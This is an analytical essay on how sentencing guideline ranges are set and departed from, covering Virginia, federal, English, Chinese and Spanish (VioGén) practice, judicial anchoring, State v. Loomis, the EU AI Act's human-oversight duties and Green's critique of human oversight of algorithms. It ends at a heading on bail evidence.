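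Judges did not fully accept the higher figures. Between July 2017 and June 2022, they stayed within the guidelines in nearly 85% of cases without an increase but only about 71% of cases with one. When they departed from an increased range, they nearly always went below it.

A 2022 law, in force since July 2023, allows the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to keep the fixed percentage increases set by statute or replace them with increases that match historical data. The commission used this power in its 2025 proposals for larceny and fraud. Under the Code of Virginia, such changes take effect on the following 1 July unless the law provides otherwise. The commission's figures for offenders whom judges sent to jail or prison allow a comparison between the statutory increases and practice.

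| Earlier violent felony | Increase in the statute | Average sentence for larceny, compared with no violent record | Average sentence for fraud, compared with no violent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum under 40 years | 100% | 85% longer | 45% longer |
| Maximum of 40 years or more | 300% | 150% longer | 57% longer |

The comparison is rough because the statute increases only the points for the main offence, while the averages cover whole sentences and don't adjust for other differences between the groups. The 57% figure is also based on just 25 people. Still, the gap is large for the most serious records, which supports the view that the 300% figure reflected a policy rather than a common practice among judges.

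The old policy also influences the new percentages, because judges imposed the sentences in these data after seeing the increased recommendations. Anchoring, the tendency of a numerical judgement to move toward a number seen earlier, would have raised some of those sentences. To learn how judges would sentence without the statutory increases, a commission would need sentences from judges who had not seen the increases, and Virginia has had few such sentences since 1995.

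### A risk score that raises only the upper limit

Virginia also widens some ranges without moving the midpoint. At the legislature's request, the commission developed a risk assessment for sex offenders that adds up points for features associated with rearrest for a sexual or violent crime. A score of 28 to 33 raises the top of the range by 50%, a score of 34 to 43 by 100%, and a score of 44 or more by 300%. The bottom doesn't change, so a range of two to four years would become two to six, two to eight or two to sixteen.

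The design permits a judge to act on the risk score but does not recommend it. It works in only one direction, because a low score never lowers the bottom of the range, although a separate adjustment for remorse does. A seven-year sentence that would otherwise be a departure requiring a written reason may now count as following the guidelines.

Judges rarely use the part of the range that the score adds. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's figures for the year to June 2025 include 133 cases of rape or other sexual assault in which the score raised the upper limit, and judges sentenced within the added part of the range in eight of them. In the sexual assault cases other than rape, judges went above the ordinary upper limit for about 17% of the offenders with high scores and 23% of those without. One reason may be that many people with high scores have long records, which have already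 raised their ordinary range. The factors that lead judges to exceed the range, such as the details of the crime, may also have little to do with what the score measures.

### The federal 25% rule

U.S. federal sentencing guidelines give a range with no official midpoint. The Congressional Research Service's *How the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Work* describes the method as keeping score, with points for the offence and the criminal record leading to a range in months. Congress limited the width of these ranges in the U.S. Code, which allows the top of a prison range to exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater. If the bottom is 30 years or more, the top may be life.

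The 25% and six-month limits are equal when a range starts at 24 months. Below that, six months is the larger allowance, so a range of 12 to 18 months is lawful even though its top is 50% above its bottom. Ranges that start higher are wider in months but keep the same proportion. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Individuals in Each Guideline Sentencing Range*, a table for fiscal year 2025, lists 1,247 people with a range of 108 to 135 months and 304 with a range of 324 to 405. Another 748 had a range of 360 months to life, which sets only a minimum.

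A range whose top is 25% above its bottom extends only about 11% on either side of its middle. Virginia's range of 7 to 16 months for a first drug sale would break the federal rule, which requires a range that begins at 7 months to end by 13.

Neighbouring federal ranges overlap, so a scoring dispute over a point or two may make no difference to the sentence. *Offenders in Each Guideline Sentencing Range*, a table for fiscal year 1998, lists ranges that include 21 to 27, 24 to 30 and 27 to 33 months. A judge who considers 27 months right can impose it under any of these three.

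Congress chose how much freedom judges should have when it set the 25% rule, and the commission had to keep its ranges within that limit. The rule does not depend on how much judges' sentences had varied or how well the score measures the seriousness of a crime.

### Starting points in England and Wales

The Sentencing Council, an official body that includes judges, writes guidelines for courts in England and Wales. A judge places the case in a category according to the harm done and the offender's culpability. Each category has a starting point and a range. For the most serious category of domestic burglary, the starting point is three years and the range is two to six years.

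The judge moves up from the starting point for features such as previous convictions and down for features such as remorse. After these adjustments, the judge takes off up to a third for a guilty plea. A burglar in this category can therefore receive 16 months, which is two years less a third, without any departure from the guideline. Anyone who compares final sentences with the published range needs to add the discount back first.

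The starting point, which serves as the central figure, is one year above the bottom of the burglary range and three years below the top, so there is more room for aggravating features than for mitigating ones. When the council writes a guideline, it must by law consider the sentences that courts currently pass, as well as consistency, the effect on victims, public confidence, and the cost and effectiveness of different sentences. It can therefore keep current practice or try to change it.

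English law also has a range for the whole offence and, within it, a narrower range for each category of the offence. A judge must stay within the offence range unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice, but has no separate legal duty to stay within the category range. For domestic burglary, the offence range runs from a community order, which involves no prison, to six years in prison. A study that counted every sentence outside the category range as a departure would find far more departures than one that used the offence range.

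### Percentages in China

China's Supreme People's Court and its top prosecuting body, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, set out a more arithmetical method in their 2021 guiding opinions on sentencing for common crimes. The court chooses a starting point for the basic facts of the offence and adds time for features such as further victims. It then adjusts the result by percentages for circumstances such as surrender, confession or an earlier conviction. After considering the whole case, the judge or panel may move the adjusted figure by up to 20% either way. If the sentence would still be disproportionate, the case goes to the court's adjudication committee, a group of its senior judges.

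For an assault that seriously injured one person, for example, the starting point must be between three and five years. If a judge chooses four years, or 48 months, and adds 25% because the offender legally counts as a recidivist, the adjusted figure is 60 months. The final margin then allows a sentence of 48 to 72 months.

The judge has much more leeway than the final 20%, because the earlier steps also involve choices. The increase for recidivism, for example, can be anything from 10% to 40%. A judge who takes the lowest option each time arrives at the legal minimum of three years. One who takes the highest starts at 60 months, raises it to 84 and ends at about 101, which is more than eight years. Both sentences comply with every percentage in the document. A designer who wants to know how much freedom a procedure allows has to multiply through the choices at every step, starting with the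 first.

### Ten past sentences

To compare the methods, suppose that ten offenders with the same worksheet score received sentences of 12, 18, 20, 24, 26, 30, 34, 40, 60 and 96 months.

The central figure could be the median, 28 months, or the mean, 36. The mean is higher than seven of the ten sentences because the two longest pull it up. If the 96-month sentence had been 60 months, the mean would have dropped to 32.4 and the median would have stayed the same, so the median better describes a typical case. But if a state adopted the median and judges always followed it, the ten offenders would serve 280 months in total instead of 360, a cut of 22%. Using the mean would leave the total unchanged. The choice between them is therefore partly a decision about how much imprisonment there should be.

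Linear regression estimates means, not medians, which could partly explain why, in Virginia, 76% of the longer sentences within the range fall below the midpoint. If the midpoint were the median of the sentences judges now impose, the share would be closer to half.

With the median as the central figure, three ways of setting the width give these results:

| Method | Range in months | Past sentences inside it | Number |
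|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of past sentences | 20 to 40 | 20, 24, 26, 30, 34, 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Median plus or minus 20% | 22.4 to 33.6 | 24, 26, 30 | 3 of 10 |
| Federal-style range | 24 to 30 | 24, 26, 30 | 3 of 10 |

The middle "half" contains six of the ten sentences because a quarter of ten is two and a half, which is rounded down to two when removing sentences from each end. The last two methods cover the same three sentences here by coincidence. The federal range of 27 to 33 months also contains the median but covers only one of the ten sentences.

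The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission has proposed another method for larceny and fraud. It had long set the range's limits by percentages, but the reference material was incomplete and staff found the old calculations hard to reproduce. The proposed limits lie one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, above and below the score. In the commission's example, sentences at a score of 10 have a standard deviation of four months, so the range is 6 to 14 months. The commission then smooths the limits so that they do not jump from one score to the next.

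This method is easy to explain, but extreme sentences affect it strongly. The ten sentences have a standard deviation of about 25 months, so the range around their mean would run from 11 to 61 months and cover nine of them. Without the 96-month sentence, the standard deviation would be about 14 months. Smoothing would reduce this effect. But even with bell-shaped data, one standard deviation each way covers about 68% of cases rather than the middle half. Switching from the middle half to this method can therefore raise the concurrence rate even if judges sentence exactly as before. The commission expects the new ranges to keep reflecting past sentences and concurrence rates, and it can check whether they do.

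### What the width stands for

A range of 20 to 40 months may reflect statistical uncertainty, legitimate differences in moral judgment or a political compromise. The numbers on the worksheet are the same in each case, but the reason for the range affects how a judge should use it and how a commission should fix it.

*Statistical uncertainty* is doubt about where the central figure lies. Suppose the ten offenders are a random sample of a large group. Each sentence is equally likely to fall above or below the group's true median. The span from the second-lowest sentence to the second-highest, 18 to 60 months, misses the true median only if at least nine of the ten fall on the same side, which happens in 22 of 1,024 equally likely patterns, or about 2% of the time. With 1,000 sentences spread in the same way, an interval of similar reliability would be only a few months wide. The middle half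 of the sentences would still run from about 20 to 40 months, because collecting more data does not reduce disagreement among judges.

*Legitimate moral variety* is the room that Morris's outer limits of desert leave for judges to weigh the purposes of punishment differently. The width of a range meant to allow for this variety should come from an argument about which sentences are defensible, and past sentences are at best evidence for that argument. Past sentences also vary because of case facts that the worksheet omits, which may justify a difference, and because of the habits and moods of particular judges, which do not. A commission that uses the middle half of past sentences as its range accepts all these sources of variation in whatever proportion they occur.

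A *political compromise* fixes the width by agreement or authority, as with the federal 25% rule and Virginia's one-sided limits for sex offenders. Such choices can be legitimate, since elected legislatures are entitled to set punishment, but they do not show what judges usually do or what an offender deserves.

A range will be too narrow if it reflects only uncertainty about the typical sentence and leaves out differences in moral judgment about what the sentence should be. A vendor with 100,000 past cases could report that the typical sentence is 28 months, give or take a few weeks, and a court might then treat 33 months as an error. But the few weeks are the margin of error in the vendor's estimate of the median, so they don't show whether 33 months is a reasonable sentence.

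The opposite mistake occurs with rare offences. If a commission has ten cases and publishes a range of 18 to 60 months because it cannot locate the median more closely, judges may read the range as permission to choose any sentence in it. The commission can avoid this by collecting more cases or by publishing no range for the time being. When Virginia's legislature divided robbery into new degrees in 2021, the state's commission withdrew its robbery guidelines until it had enough sentences under the new law. Its 2025 proposals also leave out larceny offences for which fewer than five people in the sample had been to jail or prison.

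People may also mistake a policy choice for a measurement of past practice. A new judge in Virginia who saw a midpoint of 33.5 years for rape, in guidelines known to be based on past sentences, could easily have thought that other judges usually imposed about that much. A judge who gave a lower sentence would then seem like an outlier, even though that sentence might have been closer to what courts imposed before the statute. Printing the historical figure beside the increased one would prevent this confusion with little effort.

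Designers can often tell why a range has the width it does by asking what would justify changing that width. The width reflects uncertainty if a larger sample would justify a change, moral variety if a better argument about punishment would, and a compromise if it would take a vote.

### Too narrow and too wide

If judges kept sentencing as they had before, a range of 24 to 30 months would make seven of the ten example sentences departures. Judges would have to explain ordinary decisions as often as unusual ones. They would probably use stock phrases, and readers would have trouble finding the true broken-leg cases.

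If the judges followed the range instead, the 12-month sentence would rise to 24 months and the 96-month sentence would fall to 30. That would be an improvement if the old sentences differed only because one judge was lenient and another harsh, but an injustice if the offender who got 12 months had played a trivial part in the crime, the one who got 96 had done exceptional harm, and the worksheet had no line for either fact. A narrow range, like a mandatory minimum, also shifts leeway from the judge to the lawyers, who have good reason to bargain over the facts that determine the score.

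The problems with a range that is too wide are harder to see. A range of 12 to 96 months would cover all ten sentences and produce a perfect concurrence rate, but one offender could serve eight times as long as another with the same score. A range covering the middle half of the sentences is narrower, but it still allows one judge to give 20 months and another 40 for similar crimes, without either having to write down a reason. A count of departures does not detect unexamined judgement within the range. In Virginia, rounding gives judges slightly more room, because the commission generally counts a sentence within 5% of the recommendation as following it.

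A high concurrence rate is weak evidence that a range has the right width. Virginia's ranges should contain about half of past prison terms, yet judges follow the guidelines in about four-fifths of cases. The guidelines may have made sentences more similar, as intended. But the rate also includes recommendations of probation and the rounding and other allowances, so it would exceed one half even if the ranges had not influenced any judge.

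Whether a range is wide enough also depends on what a judge has to do to leave it. Six months either way may be enough if the judge can go outside the range by writing a one-sentence explanation, while even twenty months may be too little if no judge can go outside it.

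## Writing the rules for departing from the figure

Some systems let a judge go outside the range with only a line of explanation. Others require a ground from a list, a supervisor's signature or reasons that will survive an appeal. All of these requirements make it harder to depart from the range, and a good rule discourages departures based on a hunch more than those based on a specific fact that the estimate left out and that clearly changes the prediction.

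### Open and listed grounds

Under Minnesota's sentencing guidelines, judges must stay within the range unless "identifiable, substantial, and compelling circumstances" justify leaving it. The guidelines give examples, such as a minor role in the crime or a particularly vulnerable victim, but judges may rely on others. They may not rely on certain grounds, including race, sex and employment.

Virginia's judges may depart from the sentencing guidelines for any reason. Virginia CLE's *Discretionary Sentencing Guidelines* (2018), a chapter in a manual for defence lawyers, gives an example. If the guidelines recommend an exceptionally long sentence because of a 30-year-old robbery conviction, a lawyer might argue that the court could reasonably go lower because the present crime is nonviolent.

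A closed list of grounds would make departures easier to check, but it fails in the cases that most need a departure. A broken-leg fact is missing from the formula because it is rare, and the people who write the list are unlikely to think of it either. Judges also avoid lists when they can. American federal judges came to prefer variances to the specific departure provisions in their sentencing manual.

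A list of forbidden grounds is easier to write in advance, because the designers know which facts the figure already includes. They could forbid judges to depart on those facts alone. That would stop a judge from adding time for a long record that has already raised the score, but it would also rule out the argument about the old robbery, where the judge has no new information but thinks the worksheet gives an old conviction too much weight. If the judge is right, the worksheet is wrong for everyone with an old conviction, and the commission should correct it. A departure form could therefore have separate boxes for "a fact that the figure omits" and "a fact that the figure weighs wrongly", so that the commission learns about both.

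### Written reasons and appeals

Minnesota and Virginia both require judges to give reasons for departing from the guidelines, but only Minnesota enforces this requirement on appeal. In *Williams v. State* (1985), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a departure cannot stand if the judge stated no reasons for it at sentencing. Either side in Minnesota can appeal a sentence, and a jury must usually find the facts behind an upward departure unless the defendant admits them. In Virginia, the judge must file a written explanation, but failing to file one is not a ground for appeal, as Virginia CLE points out. Nor is any other failure to apply the guidelines properly, although a judge who accepts a plea agreement for a sentence within the guidelines must follow the agreement.

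The reasons therefore protect the defendant and the prosecution in Minnesota, where appeal courts can work out over the years what "substantial and compelling" means. In Virginia they mainly inform the commission, which uses them to revise the guidelines. A Virginia defendant who gets five years without explanation when the top of the range was four has little to challenge.

Under Minnesota's approach, a judge who expects an appeal may stay within the range even when a departure is plainly right, because a sentence within the range is much less likely to be overturned. Appeals are also slow, and someone with a short sentence may finish it before the court rules. Virginia's judges follow the guidelines in about four-fifths of cases without any threat of reversal, so a state does not need strict review to get a high concurrence rate. Without strict review, however, defendants lose a remedy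 when a judge departs on a whim.

Written reasons can also be uninformative. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, notes that American federal judges need not explain in depth how they reached a sentence and that appeal courts review it leniently. That makes the judge nearly as opaque as the algorithm. A judge who dislikes a defendant's manner can write "lack of remorse", and nobody reading the form could tell that dislike was the real reason.

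A useful reason includes a fact, its source, why the figure does not already reflect it, and how much it changes the decision. "Two of the five arrests belong to another man of the same name; without them the score falls from 5 to 3" meets this standard, while "seriousness of the offence" does not. A clerk could check the first reason in minutes. But if a rule requires reasons only for departures, a judge in a hurry can avoid writing anything by following a bad recommendation. Requiring short reasons in a random sample of the cases where judges followed the figure would reduce that temptation and add only a modest amount of work.

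### Virginia's box for remorse

In July 2021 Virginia began counting one common group of departures as within the guidelines range. A judge who finds that the defendant gave substantial assistance in catching or prosecuting others, accepted responsibility or expressed remorse can tick a box on the guidelines form, which lowers the bottom of the range. The bottom drops to zero if it was three years or less, and by half if it was higher. The midpoint and the top stay the same. A sentence within the new range counts as following the guidelines and needs no written reason.

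The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission based the change on 1,428 cases from the five years to June 2020 in which judges had gone below the guidelines and cited one of these grounds. These were 1% to 2% of all cases but about 13% of downward departures. In nearly three-quarters of the 1,428 cases the judge had imposed probation, which is why the bottom of most ranges now drops to zero.

A good argument for the change is that when many judges depart for the same reason, the reason is no longer exceptional, and guidelines meant to describe practice should include it. The commission also tried to avoid what happened in the federal system, where 97% of defendants get a reduction for accepting responsibility, nearly always because they pleaded guilty, so the reduction does little to distinguish between them. In the Virginia cases where judges gave details, the defendant had done more than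 plead guilty, such as repaying the victim in full, entering treatment voluntarily or turning themselves in. The commission suggests that judges tick the box only if they would otherwise have departed on one of these grounds, although nobody can check whether they would have.

The new range can be very wide. A range of two to four years becomes zero to four, so probation and four years in prison both follow the guidelines, and the judge need not explain either. Oddly, the rule can also turn a two-month difference in the original recommendation into a 19-month one, because a lower limit of 36 months falls to zero while one of 38 months falls to 19.

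The grounds are loose too. Later in 2021 the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission answered requests for guidance with a list of eleven reasons that judges had given in the past. Several describe real conduct before sentencing, such as preventing the crime from becoming worse. But the list also includes keeping a job and finishing school, even though the commission deliberately leaves employment and education off its worksheets. Two other reasons are having little or no criminal record, which the worksheet has already counted, and the defendant's demeanour in court, which is one of the cues most likely to mislead a judge. Judges used to have to give a written reason when they relied on unexamined judgements like these, but now they only have to tick a box.

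The evidence behind the change is also one-sided. The commission studied only cases in which judges had departed from the range and mentioned remorse or cooperation. It missed defendants who were just as sorry but were sentenced within the range, because judges had no reason to write anything about them. The data therefore do not show how often judges noticed remorse and stayed within the range anyway.

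The change also weakens the study's main source, the written departure reasons. The commission called them the only reliable way to identify these cases, but judges who tick the box no longer have to write them. The concurrence rate could also rise by a percentage point or two even if judges sentenced exactly as before, because some former departures now count as concurrence. Comparisons of Virginia's rates before and after July 2021 need to allow for this.

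Minnesota is stricter about remorse. Its courts may count it as one sign that a defendant would do well on probation instead of in prison. But in *State v. Solberg* (2016) the state's supreme court held that remorse does not generally justify a shorter prison term unless it makes the offence itself less serious. Virginia could keep using boxes but print a separate one for each ground, with a line for what the defendant did. That would recover much of what the state lost. Virginia took a step in this direction in July 2021, when it began requiring a one-page form that records details of the case. Only 40% of the state's felony cases have a full background report, and the defence can use the new form to add other facts, such as a drug problem, before the judge decides.

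### Departures in one direction only

A rule can also let people go above the figure but not below it, or the reverse. The usual example is VioGén, the system police in most of Spain use to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officers fill in a form about the violence, the man, the woman and their circumstances, and a formula assigns a risk level that determines what protection she gets. Police have made more than seven million of these assessments since 2007.

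The current VioGén protocol, in force since mid-2025, lets officers change the system's result when their information warrants it. Its general provisions, in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of the Interior, do not specify a direction for the change, although descriptions of VioGén often state that officers may raise the level but not lower it. The officer makes the final decision, whether or not it agrees with the system's result, within the protocol's other rules.

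Officers have lowered ratings in the past. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which a woman reported her husband and asked the Civil Guard for a protection order. The formula rated her risk as "low", and the officers lowered this to "not appreciated", the lowest level at the time, without inquiring further. In September 2020 a national court ruled against the Interior Ministry for failing to protect her properly.

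The 2025 protocol removes the "not appreciated" level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Ministry of the Interior explains that some women rated "not appreciated" were later attacked, in a few cases seriously. With that level gone, officers can no longer repeat this particular override, regardless of the rule on the direction of overrides. The change does not help women whom the formula itself rates too low. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes one such case.

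One-way rules make sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose that leaving a woman unprotected before an attack is ten times as bad as protecting her unnecessarily. Raising her level is then worthwhile if there is more than a one in eleven chance that protection would prevent an attack, so the policy could be right even if most of the officers' increases turned out to be unnecessary. In bail or sentencing, where the defendant's liberty is at stake, the same reasoning might support a rule that makes it easier for judges to go below the figure than above it.

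The argument depends on the formula not already allowing for the difference. If the designers set the boundary for "high" with the harm of a missed attack in mind, an officer who raises the level "to be safe" counts that harm twice. Raising levels also uses up officers and patrols, and a police force with too many high-risk cases will protect each woman less. A one-way rule therefore works best when officers must cite a fact that the form leaves out.

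### A supervisor's approval and limits on override rates

Some agencies require a second person to approve overrides. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) mentions such rules in child protection and in juvenile detention, where staff must write a justification and get a supervisor to agree. Green leaves the effect of these rules to future research.

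Requiring approval for overrides can expose weak hunches. An officer who has to explain to a colleague why a polite defendant is safer than the score indicates may realize there is little reason to think so. But the supervisor usually hears the officer's account and sees the same file, so the second opinion is not very independent. And if only overrides need approval, a tired officer has one more reason to accept the figure. The requirement also fits poorly with courts, where judges are supposed to decide independently. China's adjudication committees, which take over when a sentence within the ordinary margin would be disproportionate, are an exception that many legal systems would not accept.

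Limits on the override rate are blunter. Some American juvenile detention programmes aim to keep overrides below about a fifth of cases, on the theory that a tool that staff override more often is no longer guiding decisions. Such a limit is easy to monitor and may prompt useful questions about the tool. But if it is a binding cap on individual judges, whether a judge can depart in every case that warrants it depends heavily on luck. Suppose 5% of cases are broken-leg cases and each judge may override the tool in no more than 10%. A judge with 20 cases may depart in two and has about a one in thirteen chance of getting three or more broken-leg cases. A judge with 200 cases has only about a one in a thousand chance of getting more than the cap allows. If exceeding the limit instead triggers a review of the tool or of the judge's reasons, no judge has to decide a case wrongly to comply.

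Some regulators worry instead that reviewers override the algorithm too rarely. Green cites British and European guidance on data protection that treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. An agency that tried to address both concerns would need a minimum override rate as well as a maximum. Neither limit would measure whether the overrides were good, and an officer could meet the minimum by overriding estimates at random.

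### Whether to see the figure first

A judge who sees a recommended sentence before thinking about the case may never form an independent view of it. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports the best-known evidence, from experiments with German legal professionals. In one experiment, participants read about a rape case and imagined that a journalist had telephoned to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a given figure. The figure was one year for one group and three years for the other. The first group gave an average sentence of about 25 months, and the second gave about 33.

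In another experiment, participants read about a shoplifter and threw a pair of dice to determine the sentence the prosecutor would demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always three or nine. Participants who threw a three gave sentences of about five months on average, and those who threw a nine gave about eight, although they knew the number was supposed to be random. Experience and expertise did not reduce the effect. A further experiment suggested that the effect occurs because a high number brings arguments against the defendant to mind more readily than a low one does.

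These were written cases with no real defendants, and many of the participants were junior lawyers, but they show that a number can change a sentence even when it is uninformative. A guideline or a risk score is informative, so some movement toward it is desirable. Sentencing guidelines are partly meant to anchor sentences, and Donohue cites a U.S. Supreme Court opinion that praises the federal guidelines for doing so. The danger is that part of this movement does not depend on the figure's quality, so judges will move toward a bad figure too.

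Donohue distinguishes this "starting-point anchoring" from "philosophy anchoring". American judges are supposed to consider retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation, which means preventing crime by locking people up. A risk score is relevant only to incapacitation. A judge who sees three bar charts of risk, each with a score from one to ten, and no chart of what the crime deserves may give danger more weight than it is supposed to have under the law. Donohue thinks this is worse than anchoring on a guideline range, because guidelines are designed to balance several purposes and judges often depart from them. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight after seeing a risk assessment.

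Donohue presents this as a problem of machine learning in particular, but a score that a clerk adds up by hand would seem to direct attention to risk in the same way. The objection to giving risk this added weight is much stronger at sentencing than in a bail hearing, where the main legal question is the risk of flight or new crimes, and a score that focuses the judge on risk may be helpful.

One remedy is to have the judge write down a provisional decision before seeing the figure. Green reports that asking for a preliminary decision first can improve how people work with algorithms, and considers this one of the more promising ideas. The statistical reason is that averaging two independent estimates cancels some of their errors. If a judge and a formula each typically miss a defendant's true risk by ten percentage points, in unrelated ways, their average typically misses by only about seven.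 If the judge instead starts from the formula's estimate and adjusts it slightly, the two estimates share most of their error and most of this benefit disappears. It also disappears if the judge's errors are much larger than the formula's, because a simple average then gives the judge too much weight.

However, judges may become attached to their provisional decisions. A judge who has written "six years" may defend it against a range of two to four, but might have settled on four after seeing the range first. Provisional decisions also take time, which a court that spends a few minutes on each bail hearing may not have. A compromise is for judges to record the important facts of the case before seeing the figure and their decision afterward. At sentencing, McLeod's proposal to fix the maximum deserved sentence first would serve a similar purpose.

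Provisional sentences would also give a commission like Virginia's the data it lacks on how judges sentence without its recommendations. If judges in even a tenth of cases wrote down a sentence before seeing the recommendation, the commission could tell how much its recommendations changed their decisions.

### Legal demands

American courts have mostly permitted risk scores at sentencing on the condition that the judge keeps control. In *State v. Loomis*, the defendant had high COMPAS scores for all three kinds of risk. He objected that the tool was secret, that it described groups rather than him, and that it used gender. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the trial judge had explained that independent factors supported it.

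According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* allows judges to use risk scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of probation. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. One concurring opinion says a judge may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. In another concurrence, Abrahamson adds that judges must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

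The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because deciding whether to divert someone from prison is also deciding whether to imprison them. The law professor Christopher Slobogin made a similar point in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, saying that someone with a high score is much less likely to avoid prison, other things being equal. Green goes further and calls the ruling circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence.

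The ruling can be defended against part of this criticism. A court can reasonably use a score to set how often someone on probation has to report without using it to decide whether they go to prison, and a factor can count without being enough on its own. But in a close case, any factor that counts may determine the outcome. If a judge is undecided between probation and prison, sees a high score and chooses prison because of it, the score has determined the sentence, even if the written reasons list five other factors. A provisional decision made before the judge saw the score would be much better evidence of independence than a statement made afterwards.

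The EU's AI Act (2024) puts some of the duty on those who design and buy the systems. Its high-risk category includes AI that helps judges apply the law to a case, along with many police tools that assess who may offend or become a victim. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their results, disregard or reverse those results, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The public body that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

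These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A court that buys a tool now will probably still be using it when the duties apply under either timetable. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act would not cover sentencing guidelines like Minnesota's. It is less clear whether it would cover a fixed formula like VioGén's.

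In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) offers more detailed but non-binding guidance. The council is a nonpartisan think tank, and a former chief justice of Texas chaired the task force behind the framework. Under the framework, any system that influences bail, sentencing or parole counts as "substantial risk", and agencies should not use a system that decides on liberty without the possibility of substantial human review. Staff should be able to override the systems that agencies do use, and should record each override with its rationale and publish how often and why they override. People affected should be able to learn how AI was used in their case, supply new information and challenge the decision.

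The framework is also more specific than most about what human oversight needs: access to the relevant information, enough time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. Bail courts would find time the hardest of these to provide. Like Virginia's original rule, the framework requires people to give reasons only when they disagree with the system, although high-risk systems should log every use. The council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), published in September, applies the framework to police report-writing, public defenders' use of chatbots and the classification of prisoners, but not to sentencing.

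### Green's objection to human oversight

Green argues that such rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that a human keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He thinks all three approaches fail because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

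An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each result without looking at it. When judges override an algorithm, they tend to reduce accuracy. "Meaningful" oversight usually includes an explanation of the algorithm's output, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias without removing it. It is also odd to ask staff to catch the mistakes of an algorithm that the agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

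Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable. An agency can praise its algorithm for being more objective than people and, when critics point to errors, reply that a person always makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. But the chief's department had chosen a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

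Green would replace reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, the agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be part of the decision. Some uses would be banned. For the others, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much individual discretion the decision requires. A trustworthy algorithm could largely make decisions that require little discretion. People should decide alone when a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the justification and could reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for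 surveillance technology.

Sentencing needs a great deal of discretion, so under this scheme courts would not use even a well-tested risk score until an experiment had shown that judges sentence better with it. It is hard to see what that experiment would measure, since nobody observes which sentence is right. The test is much easier to apply to bail.

The best objection to Green's proposal is that it holds the new arrangement to a higher standard than the old one. Unaided judges have never had to pass an experiment before deciding who goes to jail, and two Houston magistrates looking at similar cases agree only slightly more often than if they had tossed coins. If a tool would improve on unaided judgment even when judges override it poorly, delaying it until the evidence is complete also harms people. The Council on Criminal Justice tells agencies to compare AI with the best alternative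 use of the same money, which is a fairer standard than perfection. Green answers that agencies can reject an algorithm and pursue other reforms instead of keeping the status quo, but they often don't.

Human oversight can also catch factual errors, a more modest task than detecting bad predictions. The Houston files contained wrong records and missing charges, and a magistrate can find such errors without knowing how the algorithm works. Green himself cites a child-protection study in which staff overrode many of a tool's errors. A defendant whose file lists another man's arrests needs someone to hear about the mistake, even if that person could not improve on the score in general. This reply supports narrower discretion than most policies provide, in which the judge is responsible for the facts of the case and the agency that chose the tool remains responsible for its accuracy and bias.

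The two approaches can also be combined. The Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to keep the power to override, but also wants them to get independent validation, analyse alternatives that don't use AI, consult the people affected and obtain written approval from the head of the agency. It also wants them to pilot high-risk systems for at least six months and compare the results with existing practice. Because the pilot runs in the real workplace, it tests the people and the tool together, much as Green wants. Six months is long enough to count missed court dates but too short to observe a two-year rearrest rate.

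## Measuring whether departures help: the evidence from bail

Rules about reasons, approvals and appeals are worth having only if they let good departures through and stop bad ones, so judging these rules requires knowing which departures are good. Researchers have come closest to finding this out for bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail.

### Why bail is the best test

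Bail judges have a narrower task than sentencing judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where the law directs judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct before the case ends, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. Judges there may not use bail to punish a defendant or to pressure one who refuses to admit guilt. Court records show whether a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again, so researchers can check a judge's decision against its legal purpose in a way they cannot for sentencing.

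There are still two obstacles. Courts learn how people behave on release only if a judge releases them, so a judge who jails a harmless person never finds out. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Judges may also pursue aims that the data do not record. If a judge releases a risky defendant so that small children keep a parent at home, that choice looks the same in the data as a bad prediction.

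### One judge, one algorithm, the same release rate

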